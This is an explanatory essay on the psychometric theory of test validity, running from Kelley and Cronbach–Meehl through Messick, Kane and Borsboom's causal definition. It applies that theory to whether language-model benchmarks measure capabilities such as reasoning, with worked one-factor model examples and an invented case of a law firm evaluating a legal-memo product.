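# The causal theory of test validity, and whether an AI capability must exist to be measured

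## What it means to ask whether a test is valid

Test validity is the central concept in the theory of psychological and educational testing. In its oldest and most familiar sense, a test is valid if it measures what its makers mean it to measure. A thermometer should respond to temperature, and an intelligence test to intelligence. Psychologists have disagreed for about a century over how to make this precise, and over whether a valid test must measure a real property. The disagreement has since reached artificial intelligence. Researchers now say, largely on the basis of benchmark scores, that large language models (the text-producing systems behind chatbots) can reason or work out what other people believe. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, used to test many models.

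### Score, attribute and use

Suppose a language model scores 85% on a benchmark whose makers say it measures reasoning. One can ask what the benchmark scored, what property of the model the score shows, and what the score can be used for. Evidence that answers one of these questions often doesn't answer the others.

The benchmark score records how often the model's answers matched the answer key. Each question or task in a test is an item, and Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, gives a typical one: continue the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The answer 21 counts as an error of 0 and any other answer as an error of 1. Averaging the errors over all the items gives the score, so a model at 85% has an average error of 0.15. The procedure is defined without reference to reasoning, and a different scoring rule could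 give the same model a different score.

The attribute is the property a test is meant to measure. We infer the attribute from the score, and that inference can fail for mundane reasons. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a test of skill in interpreting data. Its scores depended strongly on how readily students chose "probably true" over "certainly true", whatever the item was about. The paper also mentions a navy aptitude test that turned out to involve two abilities, spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning.

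The psychologist Samuel Messick sorted such failures into two kinds in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). A test may be too narrow and miss part of what it should cover, which he calls construct underrepresentation, or its scores may depend on something extraneous, which he calls construct-irrelevant variance. For example, hard reading passages in a test of subject knowledge make the test too difficult for poor readers, and a passage that some pupils already know makes it too easy for those pupils. A reasoning benchmark could have both problems. If it held only number sequences, it would leave out deduction and planning, and if the sequences were in the model's training data, the 85% would be too high.

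Using a test score can be justified even when nobody knows what the test measures. Cronbach and Meehl point out that an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but a block test may predict something the employer does care about. Similarly, a firm that finds the benchmark a good predictor of how well models handle its paperwork has a reason to consult it, whether or not the benchmark measures reasoning. Different purposes can also require very different amounts of evidence, even when the scores are the same. Hathcoat (2013), in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, imagines twenty questions on statistical hypothesis testing. Fairly simple evidence would justify reading the scores as achievement in one course. Reading them as aptitude for statistics, or using them to place students in academic programmes, would require much more.

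A construct is different from an attribute, though many writers use the two words interchangeably. A construct is a theoretical concept, such as extraversion or anxiety, that people use to interpret scores. Cronbach and Meehl define it as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance", and one can postulate an attribute that does not exist. In a passage that Hathcoat quotes, Messick accepts that some traits may influence behaviour before anyone has formed a construct for them, and that some useful constructs have no counterpart in reality. "Reasoning", said of a language model, is a construct because people use the word to draw conclusions about the model, but the model may not have a corresponding attribute. A capability, meaning something an AI model is said to be able to do, is therefore only a candidate attribute.

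### Latent variables and the one-factor model

Nobody observes reasoning ability directly, so specialists in the statistics of testing estimate it from several scores at once. They do this with a latent variable, a variable in a statistical model that they do not observe but infer from scores that they do. The simplest version for graded scores is the one-factor model:

X_i = a_i + λ_i ξ + e_i

Here X_i is a test taker's score on test i. The latent variable is ξ (the Greek letter xi), and each test taker has one value of ξ, which is used in the equation for every test. The loading λ_i is how many points the expected score on test i rises when ξ rises by one unit. The intercept a_i is the expected score on test i when ξ = 0. The residual e_i, which averages zero and is unrelated to ξ, covers everything else that raised or lowered the score.

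For example, suppose ξ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across a population of language models, and the reasoning benchmark has an intercept of 71 and a loading of 8. A model at ξ = 1.5 then has an expected score of 71 + 8 × 1.5 = 83. If it scores 85, its residual is +2. On a second reasoning benchmark, with an intercept of 60 and a loading of 6, the same model should score about 69.

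The model also assumes local independence, which means that among test takers with the same value of ξ, scores on different tests are unrelated. Across the whole population, scores on the two benchmarks are correlated because AI models high on ξ tend to score high on both. Their covariance is the product of the loadings, 8 × 6 = 48. If the residuals have standard deviations of 6 and 8, each benchmark has an overall standard deviation of 10, and the correlation is 0.48. Among AI models at exactly ξ = 1.5, only the residuals vary, and the correlation is zero because the latent variable accounts for everything the two sets of scores have in common.

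Because ξ is hidden, researchers can't check the equation for a single test, but they can check the pattern across tests, as Borsboom explains in his doctoral dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*. Suppose there are also a third and a fourth benchmark, with loadings of 5 and 4. The four benchmarks can be split into two pairs in three ways, and the model implies that the product of the two pairs' covariances is the same each time. Here 48 × 20, 40 × 24 and 32 × 30 all equal 960. Real data may well break this rule, and then the one-factor model is wrong for those benchmarks. The same idea applies to items marked right or wrong, except that the latent variable determines the probability of a right answer. In Borsboom's illustration, a person two standard deviations below the average in intelligence has a probability of 0.70 of getting "2 + 2" right, and a person one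 standard deviation above the average has a probability of 0.99.

A model can fit the data even if its latent variable does not correspond to any attribute. Borsboom cites a 1978 demonstration by Wood in which people toss coins and each toss counts as the answer to an item. The results fit the Rasch model, a standard one-factor model for right-or-wrong items, perfectly, yet there is no coin-tossing ability for the latent variable to represent. Good fit also does not show whether the latent variable is continuous or categorical. A model with five continuous factors implies the same means, variances and covariances as a model that sorts people into six types, so the covariances that support the "Big Five" dimensions of personality would support six personality types equally well. Connecting a latent variable in a statistical model to an attribute of people or machines therefore requires a separate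 argument.

### How the meaning of validity changed

Histories of validity usually start with the American psychologist Truman Kelley, who wrote in 1927 that the question of validity is whether a test measures what it purports to measure. Validity in this sense is a property of the test. Most textbooks still give Kelley's definition, and most researchers still have it in mind, though it does not explain how to find out whether a test is valid.

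Testers in the first half of the twentieth century mostly wanted to predict an outcome, such as success in training or at college, and they judged a test by how closely its scores correlated with that outcome, which they called the criterion. J. P. Guilford stated the most sweeping version of this idea in 1946: a test is valid for anything with which it correlates. Validity became a number that anyone could compute, but it depended on the criterion, which was often no better than the test. Cronbach and Meehl imagine checking a test of "compulsive rigidity", scored from how a patient deals with the dots in a drawing task, against a psychiatrist's ratings. Asked about one rating, the psychiatrist explains that the patient seemed easy-going but had leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. The patient's handling of the dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening the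 blotter. Testers could check the psychiatrist against a better criterion, but that criterion would need checking too, and so on without end.

Psychologists can also come to trust a test over the criterion they first judged it by. Early users of Alfred Binet's intelligence scale valued it because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgements. Cronbach and Meehl observe that by 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists trusted the test and looked for what had distorted the teachers' view. This change is hard to explain if validity is defined as agreement with the criterion.

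Cronbach and Meehl's own proposal grew out of a committee of the American Psychological Association that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what publishers should investigate before releasing a test. They called it construct validity, and meant it for cases where no criterion fully defines the quality being measured. Suppose scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation needs no interpretation if the test is used only to predict sweating. It does need interpretation if someone offers it as evidence that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because the test might instead measure academic ambition. The investigator then finds that the scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. These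 results favor the anxiety interpretation over the ambition one, provided that the current theory of anxiety predicts this pattern. The match between the results and the theory supports the claim. Cronbach and Meehl pictured such a theory as a network of laws connecting constructs with each other and with observations.

In *Validity*, better known as a handbook chapter of 1989, Messick (1987) treats construct validity as the only kind there is. Validity becomes an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from scores and the actions they take on them, including the social consequences of testing. On this view validity is not a property of the test, and Messick (1990) calls it "a matter of degree, not all or none" in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*. Michael Kane made this view more workable with his argument-based approach, in which testers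 set out the reasoning from scores to conclusions and then examine whether it holds up. The professional standards that American psychologists and educators published in 1999 define validity along the same lines, as Hathcoat notes.

### Whether a test can measure what does not exist

Between Kelley and Kane, validity went from being a property of tests to being a property of how people interpret test scores. In *Validity and Truth* (2003), the Dutch psychologist Denny Borsboom and his University of Amsterdam colleagues van Heerden and Mellenbergh argue that this change was a mistake. They ask what calling the interpretation "IQ scores measure intelligence" valid could mean, other than that it is true. If it means nothing more, the word "valid" is redundant. They suggest instead calling a test valid for an attribute if and only if the sentence "scores on this test measure this attribute" is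 true. Validity is then distinct from validation, the research people do to find out whether that sentence is true.

That leaves the word "measure", and here the three authors ran into difficulty, because theories of measurement disagree about the very same sentence:

- Fundamental measurement theory requires numbers to mirror the observed relations between people. Two people with different patterns of right and wrong answers can get the same IQ, so IQ scores fail the requirement, and so do the scores of nearly all psychological tests. Two language models that reach 85% by missing different questions pose the same problem.
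- Classical test theory works with a "true score", the average that a person would get over imaginary repetitions of the test. If intelligence just is the true score on an IQ test, the sentence is true by definition, and every test is valid for its own true score.
- Latent variable theory, in its one-factor form, makes the sentence true if expected scores rise with the latent variable and, once that variable is held constant, depend on nothing else.

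The authors concluded that neither logic nor evidence forces a choice among these theories, and that the meaning of validity is therefore partly a matter of convention. Borsboom soon disowned this conclusion in the preface to his dissertation, and in the chapters that follow he argues that the attribute has to be real.

Borsboom's reason is that he cannot see how "this test measures the attitude towards nuclear energy" and "attitudes do not exist" could both be true. Messick could see how, because he held that some psychological attributes are real and others are not, and that the concept of validity applies either way. More generally, the accounts of validity disagree about whether "this test measures X" can be true if X does not exist.

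Realists and instrumentalists give opposite answers. Realists in this debate hold that the attribute a test names exists independently of the test. For a realist, "the benchmark measures reasoning" means that language models have more or less of some property, which they would have even if nobody had written the benchmark. If there is no such property, the statement is false. Instrumentalists hold that talk of an attribute is a tool for describing and predicting scores, and need not refer to anything. They can say that the benchmark measures reasoning because the word "reasoning" sums up a pattern in the scores and helps people predict how a model will do on other tasks.

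Instrumentalism is easy to confuse with operationalism, the doctrine that an attribute is just the procedure for measuring it. For an operationalist, the attribute exists because the procedure does, but each test must then measure a different attribute. Two benchmarks with different items could never measure the same capability, and the shared ξ of the one-factor model would make no sense.

Someone may agree with Borsboom that a test can only measure a real attribute and still doubt that psychological attributes are real. Hathcoat points out that such a person has to conclude that no test of these attributes is valid.

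The main accounts of validity disagree about whether the attribute being tested must exist. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) take the realist view that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On Kane's approach, whether the attribute must be real depends on what a tester wants to conclude. For language models, Freiesleben prefers to return to Cronbach and Meehl's account. "Reasoning" would then get its meaning from its relations to other capabilities, such as working memory, and a benchmark could measure it without proof that it exists inside the model.

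## A test is valid if a real attribute causes its scores to vary

In their 2004 article, Borsboom and colleagues define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if and only if the attribute exists and "variations in the attribute causally produce variations in the outcomes of the measurement procedure". The abstract has only "if", which would not rule out a valid test of an attribute that doesn't exist.

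A mercury thermometer meets both conditions. Temperature exists, and when it rises, the mercury expands and the column climbs. *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement* uses this example and adds that the causal relation should let people infer the temperature from the reading. For a reasoning benchmark to be valid in this sense, language models must differ in a real property, reasoning ability, and those differences must help cause the differences in their scores. Borsboom makes this claim only about differences between test takers, not about what goes on inside any one of them.

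### From "measure" to "cause"

A year earlier, Borsboom and the same two colleagues had left the meaning of "measure" open and conceded, "much to our surprise", that Messick had been right to find norms and values in the concept of validity. They withdrew that concession in the 2004 definition by giving "measure" a causal meaning.

Borsboom gives his reasons in his 2003 dissertation, where the chapter on validity is an earlier, longer version of the article. He argues that the rival theories of measurement become similar when they are used to explain what makes a test valid. In classical test theory, for example, if intelligence is more than the true score on one IQ test, it must be something that the true score rises with. A theory that includes such a thing is already a rudimentary latent variable theory.

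Fundamental measurement theory is harder to reconcile with the causal view because its adherents require experimental control. One can lay rods end to end and check that their lengths add up. The equivalent for an attitude would be to change a man's view of the United Nations by just enough to move his probability of a favourable answer from 0.90 to 0.92. Borsboom thinks this requirement is too strict. Some theories hold that nobody can change a person's intelligence, but even if they were true, a test might still detect differences in intelligence. He also thinks the requirement gets the explanation backwards, since we can lay rods end to end because they have length and are rigid. If the theory required only that the attribute affect the outcomes, whether or not anyone could manipulate it, it would become the causal view.

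This argument is not a proof, because a strict adherent of fundamental measurement can keep the demand for control and conclude that psychologists measure almost nothing. Borsboom admits he does not know exactly where such theorists stand.

His direct argument for the definition is that nobody can measure what does not exist, and that if an attribute exists but differences in it do not affect the scores, the test measures something else or nothing. In all other cases, he says, the test is valid. He supports this by looking for what measurements of length, blood pressure, brain size and intelligence have in common. The instruments look different and rest on different reasoning, and the only common element he can find is the assumption that an attribute plays a causal role somewhere in the events that lead to a reading.

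He also appeals to psychologists' attempts to rule out rival explanations of test scores. Those explanations must compete with some hypothesis, and he thinks it can only be that the intended attribute produces the differences in scores. He argues that it can't simply be that the test is useful, because a test can be useful in ways that no one wants to investigate. His example is the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard IQ test, which comes in a heavy box that would be useful for hitting people.

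These arguments make it plausible that a valid test needs a real attribute that affects its scores. But Borsboom mostly asserts that nothing further is needed, and critics have found this half of the definition easier to attack.

### Validity and validation

A test can meet the two conditions even if nobody has good reason to think it does. Borsboom therefore distinguishes validity from validation, which is research into whether a test is valid. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *Valid for What?*, compares this distinction to the one between true belief and justified belief. If differences in reasoning ability affect the scores on a benchmark, the benchmark was already valid when it was released, before anyone had studied it. A test can also be invalid despite a large body of evidence in its favour.

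By this standard, Messick was wrong to define validity as an overall judgement of evidence and theory. Validation produces that judgement, and the judgement is about validity. Larroulet Philippi makes the same complaint about a more recent definition by the philosopher Caroline Stone, who calls a measure valid if and only if "we are sufficiently justified in believing" that it tracks the construct.

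Borsboom thinks the confusion also explains why textbooks came to list so many kinds of validity. In his view, writers took different ways of investigating a test and named each one as a kind of validity. Asking people what they think of a test became "face validity", checking whether it predicts anything interesting became "predictive validity", and checking whether the data fit a theory of the attribute became "construct validity".

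One can accept the distinction between a test's validity and the evidence for it but reject the causal definition. Someone who thinks measurement requires only a correlation with the attribute can also separate that correlation from the evidence for it. The distinction does exclude any definition on which a test becomes valid because the case for it has improved.

Borsboom and Wijsen (2016), in *Frankenstein's validity monster*, add the question of whether using a test is justified, which they regard as moral and political. They object to combining this question with those of truth and evidence in a single verdict, because a gain on one cannot make up for a loss on another. For example, IQ tests do not become better instruments even if their use has benefited society. Borsboom and Wijsen admit that their definition is hard to apply to most educational tests, which draw on knowledge from several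 fields, so it is hard to name one attribute they measure. They accept this problem rather than loosen the definition.

### Why a correlation is not enough

Cronbach and Meehl had already rejected the idea that validity is a test's correlation with some observable criterion. Borsboom suspects that many psychologists still hold a version of this idea, in which validity is the correlation between a test and the construct itself, as if the construct were an unobserved criterion. He aims his counterexamples at this version too.

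If correlation made tests valid, nearly every test would be slightly valid for nearly everything, because two quantities almost never have a correlation of exactly zero, least of all in the social sciences. Among schoolchildren, for example, a spelling test would be valid for shoe size, because older children spell better and have bigger feet. Requiring a causal relation rules this out, since bigger feet do not improve spelling, and causal relations are much rarer than correlations in general.

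Two measures can also correlate perfectly without measuring the same attribute. The loudness of thunder and the brightness of lightning are plainly different things, but someone who records both will probably find that they correlate perfectly, since both depend on how strong the discharge is and how far away. This example counts against the claim, made by the psychologists Schmidt and Hunter in 1999, that two constructs with a perfect correlation are really the same construct with two labels. A microphone might help someone predict how bright the lightning was, but on Borsboom's view it would measure only the thunder.

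Not everyone would accept that last step, since most philosophers, according to Larroulet Philippi, do not privilege causation over correlation in this way. Some think certain happiness questionnaires could measure well-being because the answers and well-being have a common cause, even though well-being does not cause the answers. These philosophers could call the microphone an indirect measure of lightning. The thunder example refutes Schmidt and Hunter, but it counts against indirect measurement only if one already thinks that measurement has to be direct.

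Borsboom's example of the rods avoids this dispute. Suppose a metre stick gives the length of every rod without error. In most collections of rods, the readings and the lengths correlate perfectly. If all the rods are equally long, Borsboom gives the correlation as zero. Strictly it is undefined, because the formula divides by a standard deviation of zero. Either way, a definition based on correlation would not count the metre stick as valid, although it still gives the right length for each rod. Under the causal definition, the metre stick is valid for any collection of rods, because its readings would differ if the rods differed in length.

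Correlations shrink in less extreme cases too. The earlier benchmark had a loading of 8 and residuals with a standard deviation of 6. Its scores correlate 0.80 with the latent variable ξ across a population of language models in which ξ has a standard deviation of 1. Among the best models alone, ξ might have a standard deviation of only 0.25. The correlation would then be 2 / √(2² + 6²), or about 0.32, although the benchmark works exactly as before.

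Borsboom's last example is height and weight, which correlate about 0.80 in the general population, yet nobody would say that a bathroom scale measures height. This example is weaker than the others because tall people are heavier partly because they are tall. Height is therefore one cause of the scale's reading, so the causal definition, read literally, makes the scale a valid measure of height.

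### All or nothing

Borsboom holds that causal relations, unlike correlations, do not come in degrees. Either differences in the attribute produce differences in the scores or they don't. He therefore rejects the principle, accepted by Cronbach, Meehl and Messick, that validity is a matter of degree. On his view, whether a benchmark measures reasoning is a yes-or-no question, and asking how well it does so makes sense only if the answer is yes.

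He also doubts that anyone could rank tests by their validity. Suppose intelligence accounts for more of the differences in scores on the Wechsler scale than on the Stanford-Binet, another IQ test, but the Wechsler is biased against women and the Stanford-Binet is merely less reliable. It is hard to say which would be more valid. Comparing tests with different purposes is harder still. Asking whether one test predicts mental disorders better than another measures intelligence seems to him like asking whether the American baseball team plays baseball better than the Dutch football team plays football.

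If validity is all or nothing, a very unreliable test can be valid, just as a thermometer with a jittery needle still responds to temperature. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that does not come from random error. A test with a reliability of 0.36 cannot be expected to correlate above 0.60, the square root of 0.36, with anything else. Testers have traditionally treated this square root as an upper limit on validity, but for Borsboom it limits only how well the test can predict. In his view, reliability depends on validity, since nobody can say how precisely a test measures intelligence if it does not measure intelligence.

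On this theory, a biased test can also be valid. A test is unbiased, or measurement-invariant, if people with the same level of the attribute have the same distribution of scores regardless of their group. For example, an intelligence test might depend partly on English vocabulary, and one of two ethnic groups taking it might know fewer of the words. Members of that group would then score lower than equally intelligent members of the other. Differences in intelligence still affect the scores, so the test remains valid for intelligence, but the bias makes it a worse measure. If there were no attribute behind the scores, one could say only that the groups score differently. Borsboom points out that one cannot define bias without an attribute, because the definition compares people who have the same level of it.

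This definition of validity is partly meant to keep these faults separate. In *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, Borsboom (2006) argues that one reason psychologists haven't used better statistical models is that they treat "construct validity" as a catch-all for difficult measurement problems.

A test that is valid in one setting may not be valid in another. A mercury thermometer stops responding to temperature once the mercury has frozen, and scores on a written intelligence test may not depend on intelligence among people who cannot read. Borsboom accepts that an attribute may affect scores in some populations and not in others. *Rethinking psychological measurement* (Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026), which also defends a causal concept of validity, distinguishes the "validity potential" of a test, considered in the abstract, from the "realised validity" of particular scores. In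 these terms, a good mercury thermometer has validity potential, but its readings at −50°C have no realised validity.

### Measurement against prediction

Borsboom objects to Messick's all-inclusive concept of validity, arguing that test developers often cannot choose items that make a test a better measure, a better predictor and fairer all at once.

A test that measures extraversion needs items that correlate with each other, because scores on items that depend on the same attribute tend to rise and fall together. Predicting a particular behaviour, such as joining in group discussions, requires items that each add new information, whereas strongly correlated items mostly repeat each other.

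A small calculation gives an idea of how much this can matter. Take k items, each of which has a correlation of r with the behaviour and of ρ with every other item. The best weighted sum of the items then predicts this share of the variance in the behaviour:

R² = k r² / (1 + (k − 1) ρ)

Four items that each correlate 0.30 with an outcome predict 36% of its variance if they are uncorrelated with each other, but only 14% if they correlate 0.50 with each other. However, the uncorrelated items cannot all measure the same attribute. In a one-factor model, the covariance between two items is the product of their loadings, so at most one of the four uncorrelated items can have a nonzero loading.

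The calculation holds r fixed, which does not always make sense. If joining in discussions depended only on extraversion, better measures of extraversion would correlate more strongly with each other and with the behaviour, so the same items would be best for both measurement and prediction. But most behaviour that people want to predict has many causes, and a mixed set of items can cover more of them. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, designed to predict psychiatric diagnoses, may do this very well without measuring any single attribute. Similarly, a firm choosing a language model to handle its paperwork has reason to prefer a varied benchmark, even if a researcher studying reasoning would want a more uniform one.

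Measurement and prediction can also conflict when testers compare groups, a case Borsboom takes from the psychometrician Roger Millsap. Suppose, for example, that a test is unbiased because it has a loading of 8 and a residual standard deviation of 6 in both groups. Suppose also that one unit of the attribute is worth 10 points of later job performance. If the attribute has a variance of 1 in the first group, each extra point on the test predicts 80 / (64 + 36) = 0.80 extra points of performance there. If it has a variance of 0.5 in the second group, each extra point predicts 40 / (32 + 36) = 0.59, because noise makes up a larger share of the variance in scores.

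A medical school that wanted the best doctors might then have to admit applicants from one group at a score of 115 and from the other at 120, which most people would consider unfair. If it used the same cut-off for everybody, it would reject some better candidates and admit weaker ones. It could look for a test that predicts performance equally well in both groups, but such a test would generally be biased. Borsboom concludes that measurement, prediction and fairness cannot be combined into a total validity, and that the school faces a moral dilemma that no theory of testing will resolve. Higgins and colleagues also contrast measurement with prediction to argue that validity should concern measurement alone.

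### How much of a score reflects the attribute

Test users usually need to know more than whether the attribute affects the scores at all. Larroulet Philippi points out that the causal condition is ambiguous about how closely scores must follow the attribute. Read strictly, it requires every difference in the attribute to change the score, and nothing else to change it. No intelligence test could meet this requirement, because a limited number of questions will miss small differences, and motivation, concentration and mood also affect the scores. Read leniently, the condition requires only that some differences in the attribute cause some differences in the scores. He thinks Borsboom and colleagues must mean the lenient version, because requiring a stronger effect would bring reliability and freedom from bias back into the definition of validity.

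The lenient reading makes validity very easy to achieve. A benchmark with a loading of 1 and a residual standard deviation of 10 would be valid for reasoning even though reasoning accounted for only about 1% of the variance in its scores. Larroulet Philippi sees no point in singling out such tests, since a valid but very poor test supports a researcher's conclusions no better than an invalid one. He also expects confusion, because people hear "valid" as approval, and critics who now call a biased test invalid would have to call it biased but valid.

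There is some use in singling out poor tests that are valid, although the worry about confusion is reasonable. If the weak benchmark's errors are random, its makers can reduce them by averaging scores across equivalent versions. With a hundred versions, reasoning would account for half of the variance in the average score. A hundred microphones would only give a better measurement of thunder. Makers who know whether a test is valid therefore know whether adding more versions could help, but they may still not know how to repair it, because averaging does not remove bias.

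One compromise is to require an effect of some minimum size. Higgins and colleagues require a causal relationship "of sufficient strength", but it is hard to say how strong is sufficient. Larroulet Philippi considers the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale, which has seventeen questions about mood, sleep and other things that depression affects. Under the right conditions, researchers could use it to find out which of two regions has more depression. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga has argued that it is much less safe to use in drug trials, because a sleeping pill can improve the answers about sleep, and so the total score, without relieving the depression. The scale can therefore be adequate for one use and not the other, so no single threshold would be right for both.

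Another compromise is to drop the threshold and say that some tests are more valid than others. Larroulet Philippi replies that which test is more valid can depend on what it is used for. Suppose test A detects every case of depression but also gives a positive result for 40% of healthy people, while test B never gives a positive result for a healthy person but misses 40% of cases. A doctor who wants to rule out depression should use A, and a doctor who wants to confirm it should use B.

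He also considers whether a general measure of causal strength could settle the order, and takes one from the philosopher Ellery Eells. It is the probability of the effect when the cause is present minus its probability when the cause is absent. For a diagnostic test this works out as

causal strength = sensitivity + specificity − 1

where sensitivity is the share of cases that the test detects and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears. Tests A and B both come out at 0.60. So does a test with 80% on each, which a doctor could not rely on completely for either purpose. Larroulet Philippi's own figures make the point less well. He compares a test with 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity, one with the reverse, and one with 50% on each. All three have a causal strength of zero, and since each gives positive results equally often for healthy and depressed people, none of them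 is of any use.

Borsboom's comparison of the two IQ tests relied on much the same observation, that tests can be good in different respects and no common scale combines them. He concluded that validity should not come in degrees, whereas Larroulet Philippi concludes that a test is valid only for a particular inquiry. *Causal Rasch models* accepts the causal definition and applies degrees to the theory of the attribute instead, because the item difficulties the theory predicts can match the observed ones more or less closely.

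The causal theory therefore leaves the practical question standing and gives it another name. Borsboom hands it over to the statistical study of measurement quality, where it often has a numerical answer. In the one-factor model, the share of the variance in scores that comes from the latent variable is

λ²φ / (λ²φ + θ)

where φ is the variance of the latent variable in the population and θ the variance of the residuals. For the benchmark with a loading of 8 and a residual standard deviation of 6, the share is 0.64 across all the language models and 0.10 among the best ones. A single benchmark has both figures, which is a good reason not to treat either of them as its validity.

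What the benchmark measures is also a separate question because 0.64 is the share of the variance in scores that comes from ξ, whatever ξ is. If ξ is familiarity with exam questions, the calculation is the same, and the benchmark measures that familiarity fairly well. Conversely, someone who knows only that the benchmark is valid for reasoning can't conclude much from one model scoring 85 and another 83, because the difference in scores between two models that reason equally well would have a standard deviation of about 8.5 points.

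## Validity as the strength of an argument about scores

A law firm deciding whether to trust a language model with its research needs more than the causal theory offers. The firm could learn that legal reasoning ability has some effect on benchmark scores and still not know what it may conclude from a model's score, or whether it would be right to act on that conclusion. Validity concerns these two questions in the account that Messick developed and Kane turned into a working method.

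### Messick's judgement about inferences and actions

For Messick, validity is an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support both the inferences people draw from scores and the actions they base on them. A law firm might infer from a model's score that it would do about as well on other legal questions, and then buy a licence for it. Evidence that supports the inference may not justify the purchase, for instance if the model's mistakes would harm the firm's clients.

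Messick wanted testers to weigh several kinds of evidence together: the content of the test, how test takers arrive at their answers, how the items relate to each other, how scores relate to other variables, and the consequences of testing. For a legal benchmark, lawyers could check whether the questions cover the field, and researchers could check whether a model works from the text it is given or recalls the case from its training data. New evidence can raise or lower the validity of an interpretation.

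Hathcoat connects this emphasis on evidence with Messick's view that facts depend partly on the practices of the scientists who collect them, so nobody can test a theory against facts alone. Even when a trait is real, a construct is only a fallible attempt to capture it, and nobody can compare the two directly. If that is right, testers can do no more than judge the evidence.

Almost anything could count as relevant evidence under this definition, so test developers found it hard to know where to begin and when to stop. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends the similar definition in the professional standards and thinks Kane's approach answers the objection that the definition is too broad.

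### Kane's chain of inferences

Kane first set out his approach in 1990. *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes*, which applies it to health questionnaires, describes two steps. The tester begins by writing out every inference that leads from the scores to a decision, which Kane calls the interpretation/use argument. The tester then examines how well evidence and theory support that argument, and the result is the validity argument. Four inferences are common:

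- Scoring goes from the recorded answers to a score.
- Generalisation goes from the score on these items to the score one would expect on other items of the same kind.
- Extrapolation goes from items of this kind to performance outside the test.
- Decision goes from the expected performance to an action.

Some arguments need fewer inferences. If a teacher tests a pupil on 20 of the term's 50 French words to estimate how many of the 50 the pupil has learned, the argument can stop after generalisation. Interpretations that refer to a theoretical construct need more inferences, and Kane counts five.

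Each inference has assumptions, and Kane asks for evidence in proportion to what the argument claims. Hathcoat quotes his remark that one can find out whether people can do a job without deeply understanding how they do it. But a psychologist who wants to explain the scores needs a theory of the mental processes behind them.

Kane also holds that strong evidence for one part of an argument cannot make up for weakness in another. This partly answers Borsboom and Wijsen's complaint that a single verdict on validity lets gains on one question offset losses on another. In his 2013 statement of the approach, Kane adds that supporting an interpretation does not by itself support a use that relies on it. Bad consequences can make a use unacceptable even if the scores were interpreted correctly, and giving up the use does not necessarily discredit the interpretation.

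### From a benchmark score to a legal research tool

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, works through an invented case that shows what the method demands. A developer reports a high legal-reasoning score for a language model. An employment-law group in Ontario is considering a product built from that model, which would search the firm's legal database and draft one-page memos for lawyers to review. If the score is 85%, Kane's four inferences look roughly like this:

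| Inference | Conclusion | Main assumptions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The model answered 85% of the questions correctly | The answer key is right and the scorer applies it consistently | Lawyers' checks of the key; agreement between scorers |
| Generalisation | It would answer about 85% of further questions of this kind | The questions are a fair sample, and the model did not meet them in training | Results on question families that the developer held back; searches of the training data |
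| Extrapolation | The firm will get sound memos on its own requests | The product finds the current law, and reviewers catch its errors | Memos on past requests, scored before and after review |
| Decision | The firm should adopt the product | The remaining errors are tolerable, and no alternative is better | Comparison with other policies, including no assistant at all |

The argument depends mostly on extrapolation from the benchmark to the product. The benchmark supplies the legal materials with each question, but the product has to find them. The system being evaluated also changes, from a model to a combination of model, database, search settings, instructions and human review.

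Reynolds has the firm test the product on 200 past requests about whether a termination clause is enforceable and 200 about how much notice an employer must give. Before the product writes anything, two lawyers independently list the authorities that each memo must cite. A memo is defective if it omits any of these, if it cites a source that cannot be found, or if a cited passage does not support the point. The firm will accept a defect rate of up to 3% after review, but no citations to sources that cannot be found. It counts a use as supported only if it can be 95% confident that the true defect rate is below 3%.

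In the invented results, 38 of the 200 termination memos are defective as drafts and one is defective after review. The upper confidence bound on the defect rate after review is 2.35%, so the evidence supports this use. The firm repeats the test with irrelevant cases planted near the top of the search results. Two memos are then defective after review and the bound rises to 3.11%, so this result is inconclusive. For the notice requests, 18 memos are defective after review and two citations don't lead to a source, so the evidence counts against that use.

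Kane's approach doesn't require combining these results into one verdict on the product. The results also leave some doubt about the use they support. Even with no dead citations found in 200 memos, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%, at the same level of confidence. The firm chose the 3% limit, which depends on what a defective memo would cost and whom it would harm.

The benchmark score has played no part in this. The firm tested one product, whose underlying model has a single score, so the score can't explain why some memos failed and others didn't. Learning whether the benchmark predicts defects would require comparing several systems on the same requests. Reynolds says that the local study replaces the inference from the benchmark. The firm may have good grounds for using the product without knowing whether the benchmark measures legal reasoning.

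### When supported inferences do not form a chain

Other researchers had already brought the argument-based view to AI. Reynolds describes a 2025 framework by Salaudeen and colleagues that matches measurements to the specific claims people base on them, and allows for the measurements and the claims to come from different people. In the same year, Freiesleben and Zezulka set out conditions under which benchmarks that test prediction can support scientific conclusions. These conditions cover the benchmark's content and the consequences of using it, among other things. Both frameworks start from a specific claim and require more evidence for stronger claims.

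Reynolds points out that an argument can fail even if every inference in it has good support. The paper writes this as

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Here Warr(C) means that the evidence for inference C is good enough for its declared use, and C₂ ∘ C₁ means inference C₁ followed by C₂. Even if the evidence is good enough for each inference, it may not be good enough for the combination.

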